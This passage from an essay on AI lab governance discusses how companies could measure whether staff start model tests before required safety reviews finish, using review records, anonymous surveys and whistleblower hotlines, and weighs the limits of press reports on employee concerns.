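An AI company could measure its own reviews with fairly little effort, because it knows when staff requested each review, when the reviewer answered and when the test began. The time between the request and the answer shows how long people waited, and any test that began before the answer was either a workaround or a waiver.

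Records don't show why someone started early, and journalists' interviews are a poor substitute for asking a representative group of staff. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, but worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Their fear of a model also doesn't show whether they or their colleagues follow the rules for testing it. Kokotajlo, Robinson and the three dismissed employees had all left OpenAI, and people who leave may see its faults more clearly or judge it more harshly than those who stay.

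An anonymous survey could use the method Hassidim and colleagues used in hospitals and ask about colleagues' behaviour. It might ask whether anyone on the respondent's team had started a test or release before a required review was complete, and whether a manager had agreed to it. The second answer would help distinguish workarounds from waivers. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, a survey run by the company would probably undercount rule-breaking.

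OpenAI also has a hotline where employees can raise concerns anonymously, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. As at the energy company, the share of reports answered would be more informative than the number received.
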